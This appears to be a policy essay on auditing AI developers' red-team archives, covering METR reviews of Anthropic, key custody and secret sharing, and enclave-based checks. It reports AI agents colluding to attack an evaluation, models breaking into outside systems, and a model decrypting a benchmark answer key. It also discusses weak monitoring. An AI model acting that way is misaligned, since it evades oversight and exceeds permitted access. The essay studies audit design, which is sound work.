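Withheld material had its clearest effect in a review that involved little access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the August 2026 report's chapter on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The three reviewers, all from METR, worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They did not have the employee-level access that Anthropic announced that month. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. METR published it on October 20.

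The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They also thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

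The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If they are right, even a careful reader of the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much.

The reviewers still agreed with the overall conclusion, mostly because the models' abilities were limited. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims in its argument about misalignment. The first, which is closer to the reviewers' reason for agreeing, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The fifth is that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that the company already knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. Evidence of weak monitoring counts against the fifth claim. As models improve,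 their limited abilities will provide less support for the conclusion. With a more capable model, the same examples might have changed the conclusion about overall risk.

The reviewers found this weakness from examples in Anthropic's own internal document, without needing an archive of transcripts. A few examples can show that a safeguard sometimes fails, but not how often. Anthropic may have included its worst cases out of candour, or it may have left out worse ones. To find out, the reviewers would have needed a random sample of the monitoring records.

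### November 2026: published conclusions, redacted evidence

METR had far deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development (R&D). If the effect is large, dangerous capabilities could appear suddenly. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They interviewed staff and saw data on how Anthropic trained its models and how much computing each stage used, as well as test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones. None of this is red-team data, but no other case had such a wide gap between what a reviewer could read and what it could publish.

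METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It attributed much of the acceleration to Anthropic's heavy use of AI in research.

The confidential evidence seems to have changed METR's mind. METR explained that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research usually has diminishing returns and progress requires ever more computing power. After studying the internal data, most of the project's staff thought a doubling was likely, though they still disagreed. Their view of possible bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or computing power, changed several times as they received more detailed information. If they had stopped halfway through, they might have published a different conclusion about bottlenecks.

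Part of the answer was already public, however. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the documentation for one of Anthropic's Claude Haiku models had implied a speed-up of about 1.7 times, and that adding recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR had not expected a substantial acceleration. On this account, the internal benchmark data mostly refined a published number. The interviews and the evidence on bottlenecks are harder to assess from outside, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks.

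Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they covered, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR said the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal.

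Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. The argument is plausible, but it also suits a company with competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted text would have helped a rival.

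In its four-company report from earlier in the year, METR said that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. Readers could follow most of the reasoning. In November, by contrast, they could learn what METR believed but could not check most of its reasons.

METR used the same access to review another chapter of the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so it did not concede METR's point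 about the July models.

### Reviewing the method instead of repeating the test

Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, in 2025, OpenAI retrained copies of it to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. An outside team would have needed a great deal of computing and specialist work to repeat those experiments. For a less demanding review, OpenAI gave outside assessors, including METR, transcripts from the evaluations and asked what it should change. METR published a summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up in October 2025.

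This kind of review suits a test whose main weakness would be too little effort, because an expert who sees poor tools or too few tries in the transcripts can ask for a better attempt. A second team that ran its own experiment and got a different score might never learn why. But an assessor who reads only the supplied transcripts can't tell whether the developer left any out. Recommending improvements is also a different job from certifying a result. The Frontier Model Forum would count part of this work as supplementation, in which outsiders contribute expertise to the developer.

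Chemical and biological risk is harder for outsiders to review because the most important passages may be unsafe to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, piloted a review of Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological risk, but the outside review of Claude Mythos 5.1 drew only on public information. A reviewer who sees only public information can test whether the developer's conclusion follows from the published evidence, and can publish all of their reasoning without permission, but has to assume that the missing passages would not change the assessment. The October review of Anthropic's monitoring shows that this assumption can fail in the developer's favour.

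### More transcripts than anyone could read

The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face came closest to having full raw access, and their main difficulty was the volume of material. Wijk and colleagues concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored rather than stealing the answers. Reviewers could not have inferred this motive from a success rate or a summary of the damage.

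The three investigators were allowed to read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts but did not. Even if they had split the transcripts among themselves and done nothing but read for eight hours a day during their six days on site, they would have had less than seven minutes for each. They left much of the reading to error-prone AI agents, so their findings depend partly on how many of the agents' mistakes they caught.

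Anthropic ran into the same problem when it searched its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found the first three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts with an AI-driven search. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, including the fourth case, from January. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

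The outside review therefore had an effect before METR had read any of those transcripts. To prepare the files, Anthropic had to account for what it had, and it found an incident that its own search had missed.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. No audit team could repeat that review by hand, because it would take roughly 1,150 person-years at 15 minutes per transcript and 2,000 working hours a year.

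| Set of transcripts | Number | Reading time for one person |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | about 1,300 | 8 weeks |
| Anthropic's first search | about 141,000 | 18 years |
| Transcripts flagged in the second search | 9.2 million | 1,150 years |
| The whole second search | about 481 million | 60,000 years |

Random sampling doesn't help much at this scale. If an auditor read 300 of the roughly 472 million unflagged transcripts and found no incident, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate would still be 1%, or about 4.7 million incidents. That bound is too imprecise to settle the dispute over whether there were four incidents or five.

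Testing the search on incidents that the auditor already knows about is more informative. Anthropic's second search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. That is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that caught only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, so the result can't rule out that the search misses half of them. The four incidents also came from tests built by the same partner, and a search that finds them might miss other kinds. An auditor could learn more by planting several dozen varied, artificial incidents in the archive before the search begins. If the auditor planted 60 and the search found them all, the auditor could be 95% confident that it catches more than 95% of similar incidents.

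### Few cases and no comparison group

These cases include only about a dozen reviews. Most were by one organisation, and most concerned one company. The developers also chose their reviewers, or at least agreed to give them access. A developer with a serious problem to hide would be less likely to invite METR to look for it, so the published cases probably overrepresent cooperative companies.

METR has some protection against pressure from the companies. According to its *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. But it can't do this work without their cooperation. Mother Jones reports that critics have questioned METR's ability to act as a check on Anthropic for this reason, and that Anthropic's redactions in November frustrated them further. In its published reviews, METR rejected Anthropic's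 argument in May and criticised the company's methods in October, which doesn't suggest timidity. However, outsiders can't tell whether METR held back other criticisms because it depends on the company.

More fundamentally, nobody has run the same audit both with and without raw material. In November, METR had more data, more time and more conversations with staff than in its earlier reviews, and the models had also changed. Any of these could explain why its conclusions differed. McCandlish said that reviewers form a clearer picture when they have more access. That is probably true, but these cases can't show how much clearer, or whether 300 transcripts would be as useful as 3,000.

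A partial test would cost very little. The reviewers could first read only the public version of a risk report, write down their conclusions and their confidence in each, and publish a commitment to that document. They would then read the confidential material and write a second set of conclusions. Comparing the two sets would show which judgments the confidential material changed and in which direction, and the developer would not have to disclose anything more. But the comparison would be within one team, and reviewers who knew that more evidence was coming might be unusually cautious the first time. A stronger design would use two teams and give only one of them the confidential version, but a developer would have to pay for the same review twice.

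## Who should hold the decryption keys

In the audits so far, reviewers mostly read what the developer chose to give them, when it chose to. The Hugging Face investigators had to visit OpenAI a third time because the earlier data were incomplete. A developer could instead deposit an encrypted copy of the whole archive outside the company at the end of a red-teaming exercise, before anyone knows which transcripts an auditor will ask for. Whoever holds the key then decides when that copy becomes readable, and the developer can no longer withdraw it.

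The decryption key controls access only to the deposited copy. The company will normally keep readable originals because its safety staff use the transcripts daily, and rules about the key don't protect those originals from theft. A deposit is worth the effort mainly when an auditor may need the material later or against the developer's wishes, such as after an incident. For a two-week review on the developer's premises, giving the auditor a desk and a login may be enough.

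No developer or auditor appears to have published a rule naming who holds the keys to its red-team archive. METR (2026) comes closest. It says that certain sensitive materials decrypt only on authorised devices, but it does not name the key holders. Most of the useful evidence on custody comes from outside AI, from a failed election, a DNA screening service and a long dispute over police access to encrypted messages.

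### Five arrangements and four failures

If the developer holds the only key, thieves gain no new target, because the developer already stores the original data. But the developer can refuse to decrypt the data when its contents are embarrassing, which is when an auditor most needs them. This arrangement also doesn't protect the auditor's own secrets, such as test questions that the developer must not see in advance. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that external evaluation requires privacy on both sides, and that current methods are particularly poor at protecting the evaluator's. The auditor's questions therefore need a separate key that the developer does not hold.

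If the auditor has the only key, the developer can't block the audit, but nothing stops the auditor's staff from opening all 10,000 transcripts when the audit requires only 400. A government body could hold the key instead. It may have more secure facilities and may be allowed to hold classified material that a private auditor can't. But its interests can differ from the auditor's. For example, a security agency that wanted to use an attack against a foreign company's model would have a reason to keep the attack secret.

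An escrow agent is a company or trustee that keeps a key for other people and releases it on conditions they agreed beforehand. It has no stake in the audit's result, but it probably lacks the expertise to judge whether a request is reasonable. The conditions therefore have to be ones a clerk could check, such as a signed request listing no more than 400 serial numbers.

The remaining option is threshold custody, which splits the key among several holders so that a set number of them must act together to use it. The table assumes three holders, any two of whom can decrypt.

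| Who holds the key | Theft | Refusal to decrypt | Loss of the key | Secret alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | No new target | Most likely when the contents are damaging | Harmless if the originals survive, but also a convenient excuse | Possible |
| Auditor alone | One new target, perhaps with a small security budget | Unlikely | The developer has to supply the archive again | Possible |
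| Government body | One new target that foreign intelligence services already watch | Possible for political or security reasons | As for the auditor | Possible |
| Escrow agent | One new target, more attractive if it serves several developers | Unlikely if the conditions are clear | As for the auditor | Possible |
| Split custody | A thief has to break into two holders | Two holders have to refuse | Two holders have to lose their parts | Possible |

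The last column never changes because a key controls who can read a file but doesn't ensure that its contents are true. If the developer changes a grade from success to failure before encrypting the transcript, the right key will still open the file, and the auditor will read the wrong grade. After the deposit, anyone who has the key and can write to the storage can decrypt a transcript, edit it and encrypt it again.

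Sharing the decryption key makes the data slightly easier to alter. Many systems use authenticated encryption, in which the same key is used to keep a message secret and to check that nobody has tampered with it. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2015) points out that a third party who receives such a key can also forge messages that appear to come from the original sender. An auditor with the key could in principle plant a damning transcript, and a developer could falsely accuse an honest auditor of doing so.

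The developer can deal with both problems by publishing a fingerprint of each transcript, called a commitment, before the deposit. Anyone who later decrypts a transcript can then check it against its fingerprint, no matter who has held the key. The fingerprint should cover the readable text and a secret random number stored with it in the encrypted file. A fingerprint of the encrypted file alone is weaker, because some common encryption methods let a dishonest sender prepare one file that decrypts to two different texts under two different keys.

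### Splitting a key

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's method gives each person a single number instead.

When any two of three holders can recover the secret, the method works because it takes two points to determine a straight line. The secret is the line's value at x = 0, and each holder receives the line's value at a different nonzero x. All arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11, so 13 becomes 2.

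Let the secret be 7, and let the person who splits it pick a slope at random, in this case 3. The line is f(x) = 7 + 3x, and the holders' shares are:

- first holder: f(1) = 10
- second holder: f(2) = 13, which becomes 2
- third holder: f(3) = 16, which becomes 5

The first and third holders can recover the secret without the second. Between x = 1 and x = 3, the value changes from 10 to 5, a difference of −5, which is 6 modulo 11. This change covers two steps, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from the first share to x = 0 gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7.

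The first holder can't learn anything about the secret from the number 10 alone. A secret of 0 with a slope of 10 would produce this share, and so would a secret of 1 with a slope of 9. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely, so the share contains no information about the secret and more computing power would not help. A real key can have 78 decimal digits, so a real scheme replaces 11 with a larger prime number. A scheme that requires three holders instead of two uses a parabola instead of a line.

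Shamir also showed how to renew the shares without changing the key. The holders switch to a new line with the same starting value, such as 7 + 5x, whose shares are 1, 6 and 0. A thief who stole the first holder's old share, 10, and the second holder's new share, 6, would draw the wrong line and get 3 instead of 7. Renewal works only if the holders destroy their old shares, since any two old shares still reveal the key.

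Some key holders can be given more shares than others. In Shamir's example of a company that signs its cheques with a shared key, a signature takes three shares, and the president has three, each vice-president two and each executive one. An audit could also require three shares to open the archive, with two held by the auditor and one by each of three other holders. The auditor could then open the archive with any one of the others, and the others could open it without the auditor only if all three agreed.

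A key split among several holders can be stolen when it is reassembled for decryption. The cheque-signing machine assembles the key from the executives' cards, signs, and then destroys its copy, but whoever controls the machine can steal the complete key before then. Later methods avoid this by having each holder do part of the decryption with its own share. Combining the partial results produces the text, so no one ever assembles the key. A secure enclave could also hold the key.

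### How many holders should have to agree

Suppose each of three holders has a 5% chance of having its share stolen. Each also has a 10% chance of being unavailable when the auditor needs it, because it has lost its share, shut down or refused. These figures are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that a problem at one holder doesn't make problems at the others more likely.

| Who can decrypt | Exposure: a thief can open the archive | Lockout: the auditor cannot |
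|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 5% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.01% | 27.1% |
| Any three of five | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Under the any-two rule, the chance of theft is 0.7%, which is the probability that a thief compromises exactly two holders (3 × 0.05² × 0.95) plus the probability that the thief compromises all three (0.05³). Giving three people full copies of the key makes lockout very unlikely but nearly triples the risk of theft compared with a single holder. Requiring all three holders makes theft very unlikely but lockout more likely. Requiring any two of three reduces both risks compared with a single holder, and any three of five reduces them further, though it means finding two more trustworthy organisations.

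In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main academic body in cryptography, split the key to its election result among three trustees and required all three parts to decrypt it, so that no two trustees could collude to read the votes. One trustee lost his part, and the association had to annul the election, as Schneier recounts in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. heise online's *WTF* reports that the repeat election required only two of the three keys, which made it slightly less secure. According to DIGIT, the association also promised the trustees clearer written procedures.

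An association locked out of its encrypted ballots can hold another vote, but a developer that has retired or retrained a model may be unable to repeat the red-teaming exercise. If the developer has also deleted the unencrypted originals, a lockout makes the evidence permanently inaccessible.

Both columns change if the developer keeps readable originals. If the developer is one of the three holders, a thief who breaks into it can take the originals without any key, so the risk of exposure is at least 5% under every rule. Under the any-two rule, the risk rises only to 5.2%, because a thief who fails at the developer has to break into both of the other holders. If all three holders had full copies of the key, the risk would be 14.3%. On these assumptions, split custody lets a developer deposit its archive with almost no extra risk of theft.

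The deposit exists for cases where the developer refuses to cooperate, but in those cases the other two holders must both be available, and the chance of lockout rises from 2.8% to 19%. The simplest remedy is to give the developer no share, since it can already read its own originals. The auditor, an escrow agent and a government body could hold the three shares instead. The chance of lockout would then be 2.8% whether or not the developer cooperated, and the chance that a thief got either the originals or the deposit would be 5.7%.

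A developer may reasonably object that two outsiders could then agree to open everything, which is a reason to limit what each request can open. But holding a key share would not have given the developer a veto, because any two keyholders can decrypt the data. An arrangement that did give it a veto would again let it refuse access.

All these figures depend on the holders being independent, which is hard to achieve. Suppose all three keep their shares with the same cloud provider, which has a 1% chance of a breach that exposes every share. The chance of exposure rises from 0.7% to 1.7% under the any-two rule. Under the all-three rule it rises from 0.01% to 1.0%, about 80 times as much. That 1.0% is still well below the 5% for a single holder, but almost all of it comes from the shared provider.

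Hurel and colleagues describe a real breach of this kind. In August 2025, attackers stole login tokens from Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used them to extract large volumes of customer data. Using the same supplier was enough to expose all the affected companies.

A legal order can have the same effect as a breach. A court with authority over two of the holders could order both to hand over their shares, or forbid both to use them, and cryptography could not prevent this. Holders should therefore use different suppliers and, where possible, fall under different courts. This may be impossible for classified material, since a government is unlikely to let a foreign escrow agent help control access to it.

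### Distributed keys in DNA screening

SecureDNA is a working service that splits a key among several servers to protect dangerous information. Companies that make DNA to order use it to check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus or toxin. The order may be a trade secret, and the list of dangerous sequences could help someone evade the check. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) explains how the service compares the order with the list without revealing either.

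The DNA company first disguises each short stretch of the order with a random number and sends it to the key servers. Each server applies its share of the key and returns the result. The company combines the results and removes the disguise, leaving a fingerprint that nobody could compute without the servers' help. A separate database holds fingerprints of the dangerous sequences, made in the same way, and reports any match. In the illustration by Baum and colleagues, any three of five key servers are enough to produce a fingerprint. The servers regularly renew their shares, so a thief would have to break into three of them between renewals.

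SecureDNA shows that split keys need not be slow or expensive. Its prototype checked a typical order faster than most web pages load and cost about $8,000 a year to run. However, its three key servers were separate but not independent, because SecureDNA operated all of them on Amazon's cloud. That is a reasonable shortcut in a prototype, but it would defeat the purpose of split custody in an audit.

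Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) examined a later version in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* and found weaknesses without breaking its cryptography. One foundation was still the single root of trust. It generated the key, issued the certificates that the machines use to identify one another, and released the software. If one organisation supplies the software that every key holder runs, a thief may need to compromise only that organisation, and a court may need to compel only that organisation.

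The key servers also could not verify who was sending a query. A corrupt server could impersonate a DNA company and use that company's query quota to probe the secret list. Sherman and colleagues demonstrated the attack but rated the risk as low, and version 1.1.0 fixed the flaw. Each DNA company also originally wrote its own quota into its credentials, but the servers have since imposed limits themselves. Similarly, if an auditor were allowed 400 transcripts, the key holders would need to set that limit and check the identity of whoever requests them.

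Their analysis also supports the last column of the custody table. The system could not reliably detect someone swapping the database's answers inside an otherwise secure connection. The swap required a type of reconnection that the software did not allow, so the weakness could not be exploited in practice, but splitting the key offered no protection against it. The remedy was to tie each answer cryptographically to its question. Version 1.1.0 includes an optional mode that does this by having the database sign a fingerprint of the two together.

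SecureDNA's key servers never make anything readable, whereas an auditor has to read a transcript to judge it.

### Opening 400 transcripts out of 10,000

With one key for the whole archive, the holders must open everything or nothing. The alternative is to encrypt each transcript with its own random key, encrypt (or "wrap") all those keys with a master key, and split the master key among the holders. Phones already use a similar method. Abelson and colleagues explain that a random key encrypts the phone's storage, and a second key, based on the owner's passcode, encrypts the random key. The owner can then change the passcode without re-encrypting the whole phone.

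In the example of the 10,000 attacks, the developer would publish its commitments and deposit the encrypted transcripts together with the wrapped keys, which would take up about 320 kilobytes before wrapping. The auditor would then randomly sample 300 of the reported failures and send the holders the serial numbers for those and for all 100 reported successes. Any two holders would unwrap those 400 keys, and the auditor would open the transcripts and compare them with the commitments. The other 9,600 transcripts would stay unreadable even if the auditor had the encrypted files.

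The same method can limit which transcripts each member of the audit team can read. A chemist would get the keys to the dozen transcripts that depend on chemistry, while the statistician who drew the sample would get none. If a key fails to open its file, the auditor can treat the transcript as one the developer refused to show.

These limits disappear if anyone assembles the master key on the auditor's computer, because that key opens every transcript in the archive. The holders have to unwrap the record keys themselves and send the auditor only those.

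Each holder should also log every request, with the requester's name, the transcripts' serial numbers and the time. Two holders take part in every decryption, so an entry that appears in only one of their logs needs an explanation. The developer can use the logs to confirm that the auditor opened 400 transcripts and not 4,000. But if the auditor chose some of them because it suspected a problem, the serial numbers would reveal its suspicions. The holders could therefore give the developer only the running total during the audit, then the full list afterwards.

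Key rotation means replacing a key at set intervals or when somebody who had access leaves. With wrapped keys this takes little work, because the holders replace the master key and rewrap 10,000 short keys without re-encrypting the transcripts. Rotation helps against what Hurel and colleagues call access persistence, in which an outsider's access stays active after the authorised period and an attacker exploits it. It does not protect encrypted transcripts that a thief has already copied along with the old wrapped keys, because the old master key will still open that copy.

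Destroying the keys effectively deletes an archive and all its backups, because the encrypted copies are useless without the keys. Under the any-two rule, at least two of the three holders have to destroy their shares, because any two surviving shares can recover the master key. Holders can't prove that they have kept no copy, so deletion depends on trusting at least two of them. With separate keys, the holders could destroy the key to the one transcript that contains a weapons recipe soon after the audit and keep the others for later investigations. But only the commitment to that transcript would then remain, and no later auditor could check how the first one had judged it.

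Changing the keys cannot recall text that someone has already copied. A developer can have the key holders cut off an auditor within minutes, but the auditor's staff will still have their notes and any files they saved. Copies also end up in the wrong places. In May 2026, METR found that sensitive model data had accidentally got into a less protected database, though it believes that no attacker reached the data. If an auditor uses AI agents to read transcripts, the agents' logs and summaries add further copies. The number of transcripts the holders decrypt therefore matters more than how quickly they can withdraw the keys.

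The key must also be stored where unauthorised readers can't reach it. Some creators of AI tests encrypt their questions but publish the key. *BetterBench* (2024) accepts this as good practice because it keeps the questions away from software that collects web pages in bulk for training data. Anyone who wants to read the questions can still decrypt them, so a red-team archive stored with its key is effectively unencrypted. The unauthorised reader may even be the model under test. According to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an Anthropic model identified the test it was taking and decrypted the answers in March 2026.

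### The objection to escrow

Many security experts have distrusted key escrow since the 1990s, when the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with a government master key. Companies resisted, and the government eventually dropped the idea. In 2015, when American and British leaders were again calling for access to encrypted messages and phones, Abelson and 14 other computer scientists and security experts argued that providing it would seriously damage everyone's security.

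They had three general objections. First, escrow requires somebody to keep a key, but messaging services were moving to forward secrecy, in which the software discards each key right after use so that a later theft can't expose old messages. Second, escrow makes systems more complex, which makes security flaws more likely. Third, it concentrates keys in a few places, which makes those places attractive targets. For example, in 2004 and 2005, unknown attackers used features meant for lawful wiretaps to tap the phones of 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, for ten months.

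The objection about forward secrecy mostly does not apply to audits, because an archive, unlike a private message, is kept so that people can read it later. But the danger behind the objection, that one stolen key opens years of material, is just as real for an archive. Using a separate key for each transcript, splitting the master key and setting a date to destroy all of these keys can limit this danger.

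Scale and speed make a larger difference. Police access would have involved thousands of agencies and millions of products worldwide, while an audit archive involves one developer, a few key holders and perhaps a few hundred requests a year. The police also wanted quick and often secret access. Abelson and colleagues note that this would make it impractical to store keys offline or split them among several holders, the usual protections for very valuable keys. Auditors can schedule their requests days ahead and don't need to hide them from the developer, so they can use both protections.

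A developer can also negotiate the terms of its deposit, whereas users of a messaging service would have had no say in who held a key to their conversations. But the people whose real conversations ended up in the test material have not consented, so the developer should remove those conversations or redact the personal details before making the deposit.

Abelson and colleagues treat stored company data as an easier case. Many companies already keep spare keys to their employees' laptops, and the paper says this works "tolerably well" for corporate purposes, or within a well-regulated industry in one country. Even then, it warns, the escrow holder may be in another country or on the other side of a lawsuit. A developer and its auditor could easily end up in court against each other, which is another reason not to leave either with the only key.

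The objection about complexity applies fully here. Distinguished cryptographers helped design SecureDNA, and Sherman and colleagues still found flaws in how its parts fitted together. An auditor and a small escrow company probably wouldn't do better by writing their own software, so they should use established tools and pay someone to attack the arrangement before they trust it with real transcripts.

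The objection about concentration also applies, perhaps with more force than in the original debate. An escrow agent that served five developers would hold the keys to the best working attacks on all their models. It should at least keep a separate master key for each developer, preferably with different holders. For a usable weapons recipe, even a small added risk may be too high. The developer could leave such passages out of the deposit, publish commitments to them, and have a qualified reader examine them on its premises. The developer could then refuse access to those passages, and the auditor would have to count any unexplained refusal against it.

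## Checking encrypted material without reading it

No matter how a decryption key is split among its holders, someone on the audit team still has to read the transcripts. A developer and an auditor could instead agree on a program that processes the transcripts and releases only the answer to a question they have both approved. Whether this can replace raw access depends on how far the auditor can trust the program, the computer that runs it and the data that goes in.

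### The auditor's program on the developer's computer

The simplest version needs no special hardware. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, demonstrated it on a private set of training data for a language model. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, supplied PySyft, a tool for running approved code on data that the code's author can't see. The evaluator wrote and tested a search program using mock data, which had the same structure as the real data but invented contents. EleutherAI then reviewed the program, ran it on the private data and inspected the results before releasing a summary.

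The program looked for three fairly harmless biological agents that stood in for dangerous ones. It searched more than 200,000 documents, most of them ordinary web text, and flagged about 60. In the table, precision is the share of flagged documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the program flagged.

| Search term | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
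| RSV (a respiratory virus) | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |

The weak results for the two viruses came from a crude keyword search, not a fault in PySyft. But EleutherAI could calculate these figures only because it already knew which documents were relevant. An auditor who can't read the data doesn't know this, so EleutherAI advises evaluators to measure a program's accuracy before running it remotely.

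The evaluator also had to trust EleutherAI to run the program unchanged and on the promised data, a gap that EleutherAI left to future work. EleutherAI had no reason to cheat, but a developer with an embarrassing archive could invent a summary without running the program.

### What attestation proves

A secure enclave can close much of that gap. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so the computer's operator sees only scrambled data.

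The chip also hashes each layer of software as it loads, producing the same kind of fingerprint that a developer uses in a commitment. It then signs the hashes, and this signed statement is called the attestation. Before sending any data, the auditor checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer's certificate and that the hashes match the software both sides approved. The attestation must also include a random number the auditor has just chosen, so that a dishonest operator can't reuse an old attestation.

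A matching hash means little unless the auditor knows what source code the program was built from. The usual solution is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published code gets an identical program and therefore an identical hash. If the operator substitutes a different program, a single outsider can expose the substitution by compiling the published code and reporting the mismatch.

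Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. If the approved code emailed every transcript to a competitor, the attestation would still be valid.

### One question about 9,900 transcripts

An ordinary program can count grades, but deciding whether a reply amounts to a usable recipe takes judgment. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose giving that job to an AI model in a controlled environment. The model must be capable and trustworthy, keep no memory of what it reads, and have strict limits on its inputs and outputs. In one of their examples, a regulator and a company agree on a model and a prompt to check whether the company stores customer data dangerously. The model reads the company's code and may answer only "YES" or "NO".

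The post *Auditor-in-a-Box* (2026) describes a working prototype of this idea. The related workshop paper, *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, applies it mainly to AI companies' monitoring of customer chats, so that customers can verify what a company looks for. The post adds recurring outside audits as a second use.

The same design could test whether the 9,900 attacks that the developer in the running example graded as failures really did fail:

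1. The developer and the auditor write a plan and both sign it. The plan lists the commitments to the 9,900 transcripts and names an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, to do the checking. It includes the exact prompt, the grading rules and the cutoff.
2. The enclave starts and creates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a file with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key never leaves the enclave in readable form.
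3. Both sides check an attestation that covers the program and the public key.
4. The developer encrypts the transcripts with the public key and sends them in. The program decrypts them and compares each one with its commitment.
5. The model reads each transcript alongside the grading rules and scores it.
6. Ordinary code reduces the 9,900 scores to one answer: "yes" if every transcript scored below the cutoff, and "no" otherwise. Nothing else leaves the enclave.
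7. If the answer is "no" and the developer thinks the model made a mistake, it can appeal.

The design accepts two kinds of evidence in an appeal. The developer can make a minimal change to the data that removes the flag, such as correcting a typing error that confused the model. Or it can have the enclave run a second question, using a prompt both sides have signed, whose answer would clear the flagged data. Only the second kind suits red-team transcripts, because an edited transcript would no longer match its commitment. The developer would also have to know which transcript was flagged. The design lets the two sides receive different outputs, so the plan could give the developer the serial numbers and the auditor only the "no". A public log records every appeal, so if a developer keeps rewording its evidence until something works, the log will show the rejected attempts.

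*Auditor-in-a-Box* argues that this process can resolve nearly any dispute, because a wrongly accused party has the motive and the evidence to clear itself. That holds only for false alarms. If the model misses a successful attack and the answer is "yes", the auditor can't detect the mistake, and the developer has no reason to object. The post suggests making the model oversensitive and relying on appeals to deal with the extra false alarms.

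An oversensitive model is poorly suited to checking whether every transcript was graded correctly. If it wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 correctly graded transcripts, it would flag about 10 of the 9,900, and the chance that it would flag none would be 0.999^9,900, or about 0.005%. The check would therefore nearly always return "no", even for a perfectly graded archive.

The two sides could instead ask whether the model flagged more than 20 transcripts. False alarms alone would then produce a "yes" only about 0.14% of the time. But if five of the 9,900 transcripts contained a usable weapons protocol, the model would flag about 15 in total, so the auditor would receive a "no" and not learn of the five.

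### Fifty-two bits a year

Each yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information. If the enclave ran the check every week on that week's new transcripts, the auditor would receive 52 answers a year, revealing at most 52 bits in total. This limit would hold even if an attacker completely controlled the checking model, because separate, ordinary code decides what leaves the enclave.

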